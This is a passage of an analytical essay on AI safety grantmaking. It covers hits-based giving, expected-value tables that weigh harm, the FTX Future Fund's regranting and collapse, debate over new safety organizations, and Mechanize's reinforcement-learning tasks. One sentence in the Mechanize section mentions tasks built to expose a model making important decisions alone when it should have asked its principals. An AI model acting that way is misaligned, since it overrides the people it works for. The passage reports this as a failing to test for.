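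Funders have done more to record forecasts when they make a decision. Open Philanthropy's staff often wrote down probabilities for what a grant would achieve, and Javier Prieto analyzed more than 700 scored forecasts in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (2022). Forecasters usually scored their own predictions, and the forecasts were about grants that Open Philanthropy expected to make. A funder could also forecast whether a founder it refuses will be running the project in two years anyway. If it is usually wrong about that, it doesn't understand how much its refusals matter.

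For the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy published questions for a later review instead of probabilities. It would ask whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still a leading lab, and how far the two organizations agreed about risk. It planned an informal review each year and a deeper one after three years. The questions are sensible, but outsiders can't answer the most important one, whether the partnership changed what OpenAI did. The critics have a similar problem. When one of them said the strategy had failed in predictable ways, a commenter under Fowler's post asked to see the predictions. The critic said he had argued against the strategy publicly since 2018, a year after the grant.

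Habryka's explanations for the Long-Term Future Fund in 2019 are more useful to outsiders because he recorded his doubts. He felt least confident about the $10,000 grant for Orpheus Lummis to study AI safety. He thought a conflict among the people at the AI Safety Camp was the most likely way for it to do serious harm. Although he gave no probabilities, readers can compare what he feared with what happened, but they can't do this for the applicants he turned down.

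A fund can also compare applicants just above the bar with those just below it. The two groups should be similar, so if the first later achieves much more, the money probably caused the difference. In that case, the fund should consider lowering its bar. Sabrina Howell used this method in *Financing Innovation* (2017) to study firms that applied for small research grants from the US Department of Energy. Winning a first grant raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from about 10% to 19%.

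The Department of Energy had thousands of applicants, and AI safety funds have far fewer. Suppose a fund compares 30 applicants above its funding bar with 30 below it, and 30% of the funded group succeed compared with 15% of the others. The margin of error on the difference is about 21 points, so the 15-point gap could easily be chance. With 300 in each group, the margin would fall to less than 7 points. Rare harm is even harder to detect. If one grant in a hundred does serious damage, a group of 30 has only a 26% chance of including at least one such grant.

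The LTFF's published borderline decisions don't allow this comparison because they don't include outcomes. A fund could get cleaner evidence by choosing at random among applicants it can't rank. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded some of its grants for unconventional medical research this way. In AI safety, a lottery would suit research stipends much better than plans to lobby ministers.

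The outside evaluation of the Transformative AI Fund, expected in early 2027, will come too soon to show how most of the fund's grants turned out. But the fund could already pick a random sample of rejected applicants and record what it expects each to do without its money.

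## Betting on rare successes while avoiding grants that could do harm

If most of the good that funders do comes from a few enormous successes, a fund could reject 50 applicants and lose almost nothing, but lose more good than all its grants achieved by rejecting one more. A random sample of rejected applicants could easily miss the one whose project would have done the most good.

In *Hits-based giving*, a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky wrote that he suspected a few large successes account for much of philanthropy's impact. He was open to supporting projects with more than a 90% chance of failing, as long as they would do enough good on average. He compared two imaginary $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. He considered them equally promising because both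 prevent 500 deaths on average.

### Karnofsky's case for hits

Karnofsky expected riskier grants to be the better choice fairly often. Philanthropists don't need to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide audience, so they can back ideas that are too early or too strange for companies and governments. Venture capitalists already depend on a few big successes. A few past gifts also seem to have done enough good to make up for many failures. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the farming research that led to the Green Revolution, which people credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick reportedly paid for all the crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors changed the American legal profession by funding long-term projects whose success they could not predict.

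Karnofsky noted that he had picked these examples for the size of their effects, not for whether the effects were good. Many liberals would say that the conservative donors did a lot of harm. The examples show that a donor can occasionally change the world, but not how often such changes are for the better. He also admitted that people may have forgotten the failures, though he thought the donors he chose would have been on any short list of the most prominent ones in their fields. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, published later that year, Wildeford (2016) proposed a study to count the successes and offered $1,500 to get it done.

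Much of the essay is about sensible principles that Karnofsky thought would rule out the best gifts. Good evidence takes time and money to collect, so a funder who insists on it will mostly back ideas that others have already explored. Experts also can't be the final judges, because the purpose of a grant may be to change their minds. He would worry if no expert agreed with him, but was willing to side with some experts against others. He thought a large group was more likely to compromise on something defensible than to choose something extraordinary. He wanted the best-informed staff member in each area to make most of the decisions, although at the time he and Cari Tuna still had to approve every grant.

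He preferred letting individuals pursue the ideas that excite them, with the better ideas gaining support as they prove themselves, over getting everybody to agree beforehand. This is close to the opposite of 80,000 Hours' advice to consult the field first. His approach works well if bad ideas fail without doing harm, but if a bad idea does lasting damage, it doesn't help much that people later lose interest in it.

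A fund can also endorse hits-based giving and still choose projects in a way that works against it. The ARM Fund lists hits-based giving among its criteria and compares itself to a venture capital firm. But its managers average their scores much as the LTFF's did, so a project that gets 5, 1 and 1 from three of them fails. The manager who gave the 5 may think the project could do a hundred times as much good as a typical grant, but can't score it any higher.

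Karnofsky suggested asking how much good a project would do if it achieved all its goals, and how much damage it could do if it were misguided. A funder can use the second answer to decide how cautious to be and how long to spend on possible objections, but Karnofsky didn't treat potential damage as an automatic reason to refuse. He also ruled out deception and coercion, because he thought people had done a great deal of harm when they were so sure of an unusual idea that they ignored ordinary ethics.

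He was more relaxed about conflicts of interest. He lived with friends who shared his interests, and he didn't want to exclude their advice, so he relied on disclosing such ties to decision-makers and seeking outside opinions. The OpenAI grant followed a year later. In August 2017 Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organizations it worked with, so outsiders could no longer check how well this safeguard worked.

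### The arithmetic with harm included

The case for betting on rare successes is simplest when a failed grant loses only its cost. Suppose a grant costs 1 unit and has a 10% chance of a gain worth 100. Its average gain is 10, or 9 after subtracting the cost. A funder who makes a hundred of these grants can expect about 90 to fail and still have a net gain of about 900 units.

The project might also have a small chance of doing 300 units of harm, perhaps by turning a government against AI safety work for years. If that chance is 2%, the expected harm is 6 units and the expected net gain falls from 9 to 3. If it is 3%, the expected harm is 9 units and the expected net gain is zero, even though the project is more than three times as likely to succeed as to do harm.

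A funder might therefore want to screen these projects. At a 2% chance of harm, a screen that removes half the harm saves 3 units per grant. The successes are worth 10 units per grant, so the screen pays for itself only if it loses less than 30% of them. (This ignores the grant money that the funder keeps when it refuses a project, which is at most 1 unit.)

A saving of 3 units is also three times the cost of the grant. On these numbers, it would be worth spending up to $120,000 on checks that halved the chance of harm from a $40,000 project without losing any successes.

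These results depend heavily on the numbers chosen. In the table, every success is worth 100 and the screen always removes half the harm.

| Chance of success | Chance of harm | Size of harm | Net gain without a screen | Share of successes the screen can lose before it stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 300 | 7.5 | 7.5% |
| 10% | 2% | 100 | 7 | 10% |
| 10% | 2% | 300 | 3 | 30% |
| 10% | 3% | 300 | 0 | 45% |
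| 20% | 2% | 300 | 13 | 15% |
| 5% | 2% | 300 | −2 | 60% |

In the last row, a screen that loses half the successes is still better than no screen, but making no grants is better than either. The grants are worth making only if the screen loses less than 20% of the successes.

The first and third rows differ only in whether the chance of harm is 1 in 200 or 1 in 50, and nobody can estimate the risk of a new policy group that precisely. A fund can't quickly learn the risk from experience either. Even if each grant had a 3% chance of doing harm, which is high enough to cancel the entire gain, the fund would have about a 5% chance of making 100 grants without seeing any harm. Successes can also take a long time to appear, since a fund with a 10% success rate has a 12% chance of making 20 grants without one. The size of the harm is harder still to measure, because nobody has a good way to tell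 whether angering a minister sets the field back by 100 units or 300.

Two sensible grantmakers could easily choose different rows of this table. Each would say the other was taking too much or too little risk, but neither would have the records to prove it.

### When to drop the risky options first

A funder can avoid much of this guesswork by following 80,000 Hours' rule of first eliminating options with large possible downsides. How much the funder gives up by doing so depends on how good the best remaining option is.

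Suppose a funder can afford one project. A research fellowship has a 10% chance of a gain of 100 and can't do much harm, so its expected net gain is 9. A plan to brief government ministers has a 10% chance of a gain of 150 and a 2% chance of harm worth 300, for an expected net gain of 8. Under the rule, the funder chooses the fellowship. If the chance of harm from the briefings is actually 1%, their expected net gain is 11, and the funder has given up 2 by being careful. If it is actually 4%, their expected net gain is only 2, and the funder is better off by 7. Following the rule here protects the funder if the risk is higher than estimated, and gives up little if it is lower.

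If the fellowship were replaced with a newsletter that has a 10% chance of a gain of 20, the net gain would be 1. The rule would still exclude the briefings, and the funder would now give up 7 units if the original estimates were right. The newsletter would be the better choice only if the chance of harm from the briefings were above 4.3%, more than twice the estimate. A funder who doubts its estimates that much may still prefer the newsletter.

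The second situation is probably common in AI policy. Karnofsky expected many hits to come from changing social norms or the opinions of important decision-makers. The ARM Fund gives the example of a niche policy proposal that officials may ignore completely but that could influence national governments. A proposal with that much influence could do great harm if it were mistaken, so a funder who applied the rule strictly could support only projects with little influence, such as newsletters.

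The funder can still use the rule to choose among versions of a project. It could pay for private briefings on a proposal but not for a press campaign about it. That loses little if ministers are the people the project needs to persuade, and it avoids giving the public a bad first impression.

### Karnofsky's warning about maximization

Karnofsky was more worried in his September 2022 essay, *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*. Effective altruists want to do as much good as possible, but he pointed out that they can't reliably define or measure the good and often disagree about it. Someone who pursues one idea of the good without limits is likely to sacrifice other things that matter. He recommended moderation and respect for many values, and thought most people in the movement already behaved this way.

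David Manheim disagreed two weeks later in *"Doing Good Best" isn't the EA ideal* (Davidmanheim, 2022). He argued that effective altruism doesn't require maximizing, and that the movement had in many places gone too far toward it and was doing substantial damage as a result. 80,000 Hours now links to Karnofsky's essay from its advice against naive optimizers.

Karnofsky's two essays are compatible, since he had already ruled out lying and coercion in 2016. But he also wrote then that any principle that would systematically discourage the biggest hits is probably wrong for this kind of giving. A funder that took this literally could drop its screen for harm, because such a screen discourages some of the biggest hits. The 2022 warning is a reason not to take it so literally.

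### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund, which launched in February 2022, was the boldest attempt to give money this way. Sam Bankman-Fried supplied most of the money, and Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, ran the fund. According to the EA Forum's *Future Fund* entry, it planned to give away at least $100 million in 2022 and potentially up to $1 billion.

The FTX Future Fund's main experiment was regranting. When the fund announced the program, it had already invited 21 part-time regrantors to find projects that large funders would miss. By the summer it had more than 100, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars each. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues explained in *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (2022) that the staff presumed a regrantor's recommendation was good and checked it mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community.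 They usually decided within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors based on the quality and volume of their grants, and kept their names private.

This is a sensible way to combine hits-based giving with caution. One enthusiast can get a strange project started, but someone else has to agree that it is safe. The check mattered because the fund had so many regrantors, any of whom could make a mistake. If 100 regrantors had each independently had a 1% chance of backing the same harmful project, the chance of at least one backing it would have been 63%.

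The fund also ran an open call, which drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks, and its staff found other grants themselves.

| Source of the grant | Grants by summer 2022 | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31M | about $185,000 |
| Open call | 69 | $26M | about $377,000 |
| Staff | 25 | $73M | about $2.9M |

AI projects got 76 of the 262 grants, but only about $20 million of the $132 million total. The AI grants included $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant called Elicit, $1.5 million for alignment research led by the mathematician Lionel Levine at Cornell, and up to $490,000 for a summer program to teach machine learning safety to as many as 100 students. The staff also gave $5 million to the Atlas Fellowship for scholarships and a summer program for talented high school students. In 2020, Asya Bergal had given a large project for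 high school students as an example of possible harm, so a more cautious fund might have hesitated.

The staff themselves allocated more than half of the money, and over half the regrantors had made no grants by then. The staff thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without giving the regrantors' opinions special weight, so only about $6 million depended on trusting a regrantor's judgment over their own. They said they would not have heard of most of the regranted projects otherwise, which suggests that regrantors were more useful for finding projects than for overruling skeptics.

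Some of the largest grants went to organizations close to the fund. Fortune (2022) reported $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million for Longview, whose website listed Beckstead and another member of the fund's team, Will MacAskill, as advisers. These two grants together were nearly as large as all 168 regrants combined. Karnofsky had defended taking advice from friends because they might spot a strange idea that nobody else would fund. That argument is weak for large grants to well-known groups, which other funders could easily find.

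The FTX Future Fund's open call brought in fewer new founders than the team had hoped. Most of the promising applications came from people already working in the fund's areas or in the effective altruism movement. In the comments on the fund's update, one reader doubted that three weeks was long enough for an outsider with a full-time job to develop a plan. Another followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter but didn't hear about the fund until mid-April, weeks after the deadline. The low turnout is poor evidence that suitable new founders didn't exist.

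The staff said they had turned down some regrants, though not many, that looked harmful or otherwise inappropriate. They admitted that they may also have lost worthwhile grants by being cautious when they were unsure. They didn't estimate either quantity in the arithmetic above, the harm a screen removes or the successes it loses. They planned a systematic review for when the regranting trial ended in October. FTX collapsed in November, and the fund's leaders resigned.

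### Risk in the donor

The harm that followed came from FTX's collapse, not from badly chosen projects. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* recounts that a Cambridge doctoral student told Reuters he had to drop out when his funding never arrived. Others had received their money but feared having to return it. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, which according to its *EV updates* equaled everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. By 2024 the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits.

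The same thing could have happened to a charity that distributed mosquito nets with Bankman-Fried's money, so the collapse is not evidence that regranting, quick approvals or projects that are unlikely to succeed do harm. The fund also lasted less than nine months, which was too short to show whether its bets were good.

But spreading money over many projects doesn't protect them if the donor goes bankrupt. If 100 projects each have an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is less than 1 in 37,000. If they all depend on a donor who has a 10% chance of going bankrupt before they can finish, the chance that all of them fail is at least 10%, however many projects there are.

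Bankman-Fried also took risks with his fortune that Karnofsky's argument for hits doesn't justify. In 2022 Robert Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours about taking a high-risk approach to doing good. Bankman-Fried completely agreed with Wiblin's suggestion that an even chance of doubling $10 billion or losing it all would be madness for someone spending the money on himself, but not so crazy for an altruist.

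This reasoning works for a $1 million grant from a fortune of billions. It works much less well for the whole fortune, because a donor funds the best projects first. Suppose a donor's first $10 billion would do 100 units of good and the second would do 60. An even chance of doubling the first $10 billion or losing it all is then worth 80 units on average, while keeping it is worth 100. Wiblin later wrote that being truly neutral about risk with such large sums made no sense, and that he had never believed in it.

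Bankman-Fried's dishonesty was a separate matter. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and Karnofsky had excluded deception from hits-based giving in 2016. It is hard to know whether ideas about maximizing the good helped Bankman-Fried excuse what he did or whether he would have done it anyway. Karnofsky took the first possibility seriously. After the collapse, he said he would keep most of his 2022 essay but make the part about avoiding the dangers less reassuring, which moved him closer to Manheim's position.

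The charities' responsibility is also uncertain. Protos' *FTX-funded charity Effective Ventures agrees to return donations* reports that Effective Ventures' internal investigation found no evidence that its trustees knew about the fraud. The trustees could still have asked how much of their work should depend on one young cryptocurrency company. A charity that accepts such a donor can limit the damage by keeping other funders and holding some of the money in reserve. The student at Cambridge had no such protection, although his project may have been safe.

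## The case for and against new AI safety organizations

Ten months after FTX collapsed, Marius Hobbhahn argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that plenty of capable people wanted to work on AI safety but the field had too few places for them. He thought the shortage might be partly due to the collapse, which had taken money out of the field. Funders might also have become cautious after earlier bets disappointed them, including Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI.

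Hobbhahn had just founded Apollo Research and warned readers that this made him biased. But he was also hiring, so he had seen many job applications, unlike most people in the debate.

### Unused talent

Apollo had many more applicants who met a reasonable bar than it could hire. Hobbhahn thought he could have started a handful of new organizations from those applicants alone. Many of them could get jobs at companies like Google and Meta, or already had them. Training programs such as MATS were also turning away people he considered good enough. Some of these people could do independent research on a grant, but he thought hardly anyone with a family or an established career would take that risk.

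He guessed that the field had between 2 and 20 times as many capable people as places. The lower figure covers people who could do useful work within a month of starting a job, while the higher one includes people who would need up to half a year and decent mentorship. He admitted that he had no solid method and couldn't publish the numbers behind his guess.

Rejections can make such a gap look larger than it is, because people often apply to several places. Suppose 300 people all apply to five organizations with 20 jobs each. Each organization gets 15 applicants per job, but the field has only three people per job. Hobbhahn's evidence included rejections from at least five employers and three training programs, and many people had probably applied to several of them.

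One commenter wondered why the advertised salaries were so high if there were so many good candidates. Perhaps safety groups were bidding against technology companies for the very best people, who could be scarce even if good people were not. Another commenter, an experienced machine learning engineer and former team lead, had done independent research for a year and a half while one safety group after another said no. The engineer later added that the post had led to a good position. This supports Hobbhahn's claim that the field was overlooking capable people, although the engineer turned out to need an introduction rather than a new organization.

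Hobbhahn also argued that the field had to grow much faster. He estimated that 100 to 500 people worked full-time on AI alignment, while the Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people and the Apollo program about 400,000. If alignment is as hard as those projects, the field would need roughly a thousand times as many people. He expected transformative AI by 2033 or earlier, so he wanted the field to grow tenfold every two years. He doubted that existing organizations could grow that fast.

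He called this part of the post fairly speculative, and the comparison is weak. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers built and ran factories, and it isn't clear what the equivalent would be in alignment research. The field has also grown much more slowly than tenfold every two years. At that rate, it would have grown more than 20-fold between September 2023 and May 2026, to at least 2,000 people even from his lowest starting figure. In May 2026, Marcus Abramovitch estimated that there were about 1,400 people in all of AI safety, not only alignment.

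### What a failed group costs

Hobbhahn thought that little would be lost even if more than half of new safety groups failed. Most of their staff would otherwise not be working in the field, and some would be making AI more capable. If a group closed, its staff could take what they had learned to another one. He wasn't worried that small groups would keep good people away from the safety teams at big AI labs, because the labs could easily outbid them.

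This argument is convincing for a junior researcher with no other offer, but less so for a founder. Hobbhahn himself thought that people who can both run an organization and direct research may be rare, and such people usually have jobs already. Suppose a researcher who does 10 units of good a year leaves an established group to start a new one with four newcomers. Together, the five do 12 units a year if the new group succeeds and none if it fails. With an even chance of failure, they do 6 units a year on average, 4 fewer than the founder did before.

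But her old employer can now hire one of the people it has been turning away. If the replacement does 6 units a year, the founder's move produces a net gain of 2. So Hobbhahn's claim about how much is lost when a founder leaves depends on his claim about talent. The loss is small if good candidates are waiting, but otherwise it can exceed the value of the new group.

The money could also go to other work. He wanted funders to offer groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year of research. A group of five would cost between $500,000 and $1.5 million, as much as 12 to 35 average LTFF grants. An LTFF manager replied that even if donations to the fund doubled, it would probably rather support its existing grantees and additional independent researchers than most new organizations.

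Hobbhahn said little about reputations. That omission may not matter much for research groups, since hardly anyone outside the field notices when five researchers stop working together. His main example of a disappointment was Redwood Research, an AI safety group that had grown quickly and then cut back, but he considered it mostly a success because it had trained many talented researchers. A failed lobbying group could do more lasting damage, which a surplus of researchers would not prevent.

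He also assumed that failed groups would close. Two to five people on a six-month grant can easily stop, but an organization with fifteen employees, a lease and a loyal donor can do mediocre work for years without clearly failing. This is why Asya Bergal had held organizations to a higher bar at the LTFF. Fixed-term grants help if the funder is prepared not to renew them.

### Too few research agendas and mentors

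Some people told Hobbhahn that the field was short of good research agendas (plans for which problems to attack and how) and that a new group without one would waste its time. He agreed that good agendas were scarce but thought a group could start without one. It could repeat other people's experiments, extend their work, or ask established groups for projects, and it would probably have its own ideas after a year or so. He knew many people who had never led research but whom he would trust to run an agenda for a team of three to ten.

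A commenter on a later plan to help people start safety groups thought Hobbhahn had missed the option of spending time understanding the problem and looking for new approaches. A group with six months of funding is unlikely to do this, because it may run out of money before an original idea produces anything. The commenter wanted such groups to have at least two years of guaranteed funding. That would make failures more expensive, so funders can't easily have both the cheap trials Hobbhahn recommended and the original research that people in the field say is lacking.

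Another objection about waste is that there are too few mentors. Hobbhahn replied that every senior researcher was once a junior one, and that many fairly junior people would already make good mentors. He argued that experienced researchers at the big labs had little reason to give up their salaries, colleagues and computing power to teach beginners, and that new organizations would give other people a place to learn to mentor.

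That is plausible over several years, but it weakens his estimate of the talent gap. The 20-fold figure includes people who would be useful only with decent mentorship, and there weren't enough mentors for them. The number of people new organizations could have put to work in 2023 was probably much nearer the bottom of his range.

Others thought a few exceptional researchers do most of the valuable work and already have jobs, so adding more people would achieve little. Hobbhahn answered that nobody can reliably identify those few in advance, and that they get more done with a team. He also pointed out that their argument could justify stopping at any number of researchers, whether 500 or 10,000.

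### Open Philanthropy's higher bar

Ajeya Cotra, who ran technical AI safety funding at Open Philanthropy, replied to the post at length. She wanted to spend more on AI safety and would consider some new organizations, but she warned that readers who started one might not find it easy to get funding from her.

She was the only person there who worked mainly on technical safety grants, and she would have to handle any large grant for a new research organization. She had started making grants in November 2022 and spent the first few months on applicants who had lost money in FTX's collapse. Since then, existing grants and referrals from advisers had taken up much of her time. She expected one colleague to join her in October. She had chosen not to hold an open call because she couldn't have kept up with the applications.

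Cotra was also cautious because, in Open Philanthropy's experience, giving new organizations their first funding often led to complications that didn't arise with academic research or career-transition grants, especially when the founders were young and inexperienced. Open Philanthropy therefore had a higher bar for funding someone to start an organization than for funding the same person to do, say, a doctorate.

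Cotra didn't say what the complications were. They could have been ordinary waste, such as a team falling apart, or harm to others, such as a founder mistreating staff, so applicants couldn't tell which to guard against. She was open about her uncertainty and said that senior staff hadn't had time to settle on a policy for new research organizations. Each one therefore needed its own investigation, which took up even more of her limited time.

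Hobbhahn had wanted a fast, standard grant for new groups, but Open Philanthropy could not offer one. The LTFF manager thought other longtermist institutions, with exceptions such as Manifund, mostly lacked either the technical knowledge or the nerve to fund projects that Open Philanthropy didn't. If so, one overworked person's doubts about new organizations affected funding well beyond Open Philanthropy's own grants.

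The same manager wasn't sure that a lack of staff was what limited Open Philanthropy, since it didn't seem to be trying very hard to hire, and people like Holden Karnofsky, who could presumably have done the job, had moved on to other projects. Open Philanthropy staff replied that it was hiring for Cotra's team. More staff would have shortened the queue, but founders might still have faced the higher bar.

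### How a safety group can speed up AI

The most serious objection to new safety groups is that they may do harm by speeding up the development of dangerous AI, which would leave everyone else less time to prepare.

A new AI safety organization can speed up AI development through its research. Researchers testing whether a model could run a cyberattack may first have to build software that helps it carry out long tasks, and companies can use the same software in their products. Researchers who discover how a model works internally may also show others how to train a better one. An organization can also speed up AI development if it trains people who then join a lab's product teams, or if it changes its purpose, perhaps because its leaders change their minds or its investors want something to sell.

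Hobbhahn accepted that these concerns warranted more caution. He recommended funding people with a record of caring about AI safety for the right reasons, whose research wasn't too closely tied to making AI more capable. A shortage of safety jobs can also speed up AI development, since people who can't find one may work on capabilities instead.

A small safety group can cancel out a year of its own work by speeding up AI by a few days. Ten people who each work 250 days a year do 2,500 days of safety research. If 500 people work in the field, it loses 500 days of preparation for each working day by which the group brings dangerous AI forward, so five days would cancel the group's contribution. In a field of 1,400 people, fewer than two days would be enough. This estimate treats everyone's work as equally useful and ignores all other effects of faster AI. Most small groups probably can't speed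 up the whole industry by even one day, but a group that finds a better way to train models might.

Hobbhahn tried to limit the concern by arguing that an organization with less than about $50 million probably couldn't train models close to the frontier, meaning the most capable in existence. That was a reasonable estimate in 2023, since Sam Altman had said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. The best counterexample came later, when the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million. But that figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and DeepSeek already had a large stock of chips.

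A small safety group is unlikely to become another OpenAI without anyone noticing. But it can speed up AI by publishing or selling something useful to the people who train frontier models.

### Mechanize

In April 2025, three employees of Epoch AI left to start a company that does the second of these. Epoch is a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and builds tests of what AI systems can do. The three were Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch. Besiroglu announced on April 17 that the new company, Mechanize, would help bring about "the full automation of all work", according to LatestLY's *Mechanize* (2025).

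A year later Mechanize raised $9.1 million, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates* and Signalbase's *Mechanize raises $9.1M seed round*. The two company-tracking services name different investors, so the details are uncertain. But the sum is less than a fifth of Hobbhahn's $50 million, and Signalbase describes Mechanize as a supplier to the big AI labs, not a competitor.

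Mechanize has about 35 staff, who mostly write programming tasks. Each task has instructions, an environment where an AI system can attempt a solution, and an automatic grader that scores the result. Labs use the tasks to measure their models or to train them through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever earned high scores. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used the same base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that for 18 months its gains came from reinforcement learning and other training after the base model was finished. A company that makes good tasks can therefore help the most advanced labs without training large models itself.

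Nobody has measured how much Mechanize speeds up the labs. The labs presumably wouldn't pay for tasks they thought useless, but they can also write their own or buy them elsewhere. Some of the work might make AI safer, since Mechanize wants its tasks to expose failings such as a model making an important decision alone when it should have asked the people it works for.

Critics were also angry that the founders had come from Epoch. According to Liberal.gr's Greek account of TechCrunch's reporting, Oliver Habryka said the new company more or less confirmed that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into work on the most advanced models. Four months earlier, Epoch had disclosed that OpenAI supported the creation of one of its tests, which OpenAI then used to show off a new model. Barnett replied on the EA Forum that Mechanize was financially separate from the donations that had supported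 his earlier work. He also said it didn't plan to make meaningful use of tests, data or tools from his previous jobs, and nobody in the discussion produced evidence that it had done so.

There is a stronger case that Epoch did harm through its staff. The founders spent years there learning what AI systems could and couldn't do, partly funded by donors who worried about AI risk, and then used that knowledge to start a company that aims to speed up AI. They might have learned much the same at an AI lab, so Epoch may have made only a small difference.

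People disagree about whether Epoch was a safety organization. Zvi Mowshowitz called it one in *You Better Mechanize*, while Dyos (2025) called it an AI governance institution in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*. A forum commenter thought it had only ever tried to understand what was happening in AI. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, said he had helped start it to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more skeptical of the risks as he learned more. Another commenter pointed out that in February 2023 Epoch was raising money to last until September 2025. An honest organization can change its mind in that time, and its donors may then be paying for work they would no longer support.

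Hobbhahn's advice to check what leaders care about might not have helped, because founders can't tell a funder what they will believe in three years. A funder could check again before renewing a grant, and Barnett's views wouldn't have been hard to find, since he had argued publicly against slowing AI for years. But an Epoch employee warned that relying only on forecasts by committed safety advocates would leave the field in an intellectual bubble. Sevilla disagreed with some well-known warnings about fast AI progress but said they had relied heavily on Epoch's work. Refusing to fund Epoch to prevent something like Mechanize would have meant losing that research too.

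People had worried about Epoch's publications from the beginning. A commenter on the post *Announcing Epoch* argued that AI safety had become too cautious about publishing. Big companies already had huge incentives to build larger AI systems, the commenter said, so research on the subject was unlikely to make them invest much more, while people worried about AI needed the information. That is a good answer to concerns about published forecasts, but it doesn't address what the researchers might do after they leave Epoch.

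Barnett doesn't accept that Mechanize does harm. He thinks faster AI will bring medical and economic benefits to people alive today, and that it won't predictably do enough long-term damage to outweigh them. He still considers himself an effective altruist, as does Abramovitch, who invested in Mechanize and had earlier helped fund the safety group Timaeus. Mechanize is evidence that a small organization can help the big labs, but it counts against founding safety groups only if that help makes the world worse. Even then, it is a single case and doesn't show how often safety groups lose people this way.

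The new company, started by three former Epoch staff, caused trouble for Epoch's reputation. Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI* (2025) reported concern that it would tarnish Epoch, and one of Epoch's directors posted sarcastically about getting a public relations crisis for his birthday. Hobbhahn had mainly considered what happens when a safety group fails, but this harm came from what staff did after leaving a group that hadn't failed.

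### Teams inside existing organizations

One commenter on Hobbhahn's post wanted more teams but not more independent organizations, and nearly all of the commenter's concerns were about harm. The commenter argued that more organizations would mean more places for dangerous information to leak, more people who could act unilaterally, and more chances to advance AI by accident. The commenter also worried about conflict between groups and about people's mental health, and thought new teams should instead belong to an established organization, take orders from its leaders, and have limited access to dangerous findings.

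Placing new teams inside existing organizations would reduce the unilateralist's curse if the parent organizations controlled what their teams published. If ten groups discover the same dangerous result but belong to two organizations, only two leaders can wrongly decide to publish it, instead of ten. But those leaders can also stop a good project they don't understand, and the team can't take it elsewhere without leaving the organization.

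Existing organizations also have trouble taking on more teams. Another commenter used to think these organizations should expand, but changed their mind after talking to people who had worked at several of them. Large groups are harder to manage and slower to change direction, and one team's mistake can damage the reputation of all the others. The first two problems waste effort, but the reputational damage is a harm, and it gets worse as more teams share one name.

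A parent organization is most useful as a safeguard when research has dangerous details, because it can limit who sees them. It offers much less protection against people who leave to start another organization. The founders of Mechanize already worked for an established organization, and they needed only their skills and willing investors to start a new one.

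## What is known about people who were put off

Hobbhahn's talent gap consisted of people who had applied for AI safety work and failed to get it. People who complain about the movement's caution usually mean a wider group. Some would-be founders and applicants never try, because someone tells them they could do harm or because they assume they aren't good enough. Others apply and are rejected because there are too few jobs, places or grants. A few learn that a funder thinks their project is dangerous. Some leave the movement after repeated rejections or months without an answer.

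Warnings about downside risk can directly explain only why some people never tried and why funders refused others as too risky. A person can also belong to more than one group, such as someone who was turned down for ten jobs and then left.

### Twenty applications in a year

In *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, a pseudonymous applicant lists 20 applications to organizations in or near the movement and the time each took. They took 298 hours in total, or seven to eight weeks of full-time work. The longest, to a research program at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took 50 hours and ended after the second work test. Employers paid for the applicant's time in only four cases. The applicant was a strong candidate by ordinary standards, and had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers.

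Only 15 of the 20 were rejections in the usual sense. The applicant withdrew from three, one employer decided to hire nobody, and another never replied.

Nothing in the list suggests that any employer was worried about harm. The applicant had been to several of the movement's conferences and read most of 80,000 Hours' advice, and thought as a result that the organizations were desperate for people and that a job would be easy to get. Howie Lempel, who co-wrote the 80,000 Hours article on accidental harm, told another commenter that the phrase "talent gaps" had caused a lot of confusion and that this was partly 80,000 Hours' fault. The organizations lacked people with very specific skills. So this applicant's disappointment came largely from too much encouragement.

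Another person had made more than 20 unsuccessful applications in seven months, which had worsened their depression and anxiety, and had gradually stopped thinking of themselves as an effective altruist. One successful applicant logged at least 101 hours on applications before starting a research post, and said this was possible only because they had more than $10,000 in savings and could move back in with their parents. Another spent about 70 hours on interviews and tests, plus about 60 hours on a paid trial, before getting a job at the Centre for Effective Altruism. A process like this favors people who can afford to go without income for a while.

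Possible harm came up briefly in the discussion. Peter, a commenter, invented a conversation in which someone offers to research biosecurity and is told that he would probably mess it up and should leave it to the Future of Humanity Institute. Peter said he had dramatized it, and his main complaint was that people looked down on donating. Another commenter wished he had been discouraged sooner. He had spent about a year on media advocacy before he learned that 80,000 Hours had become less keen on broad advocacy for its top causes, and he thought a short talk with an adviser could have saved him the time.

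### People who never applied

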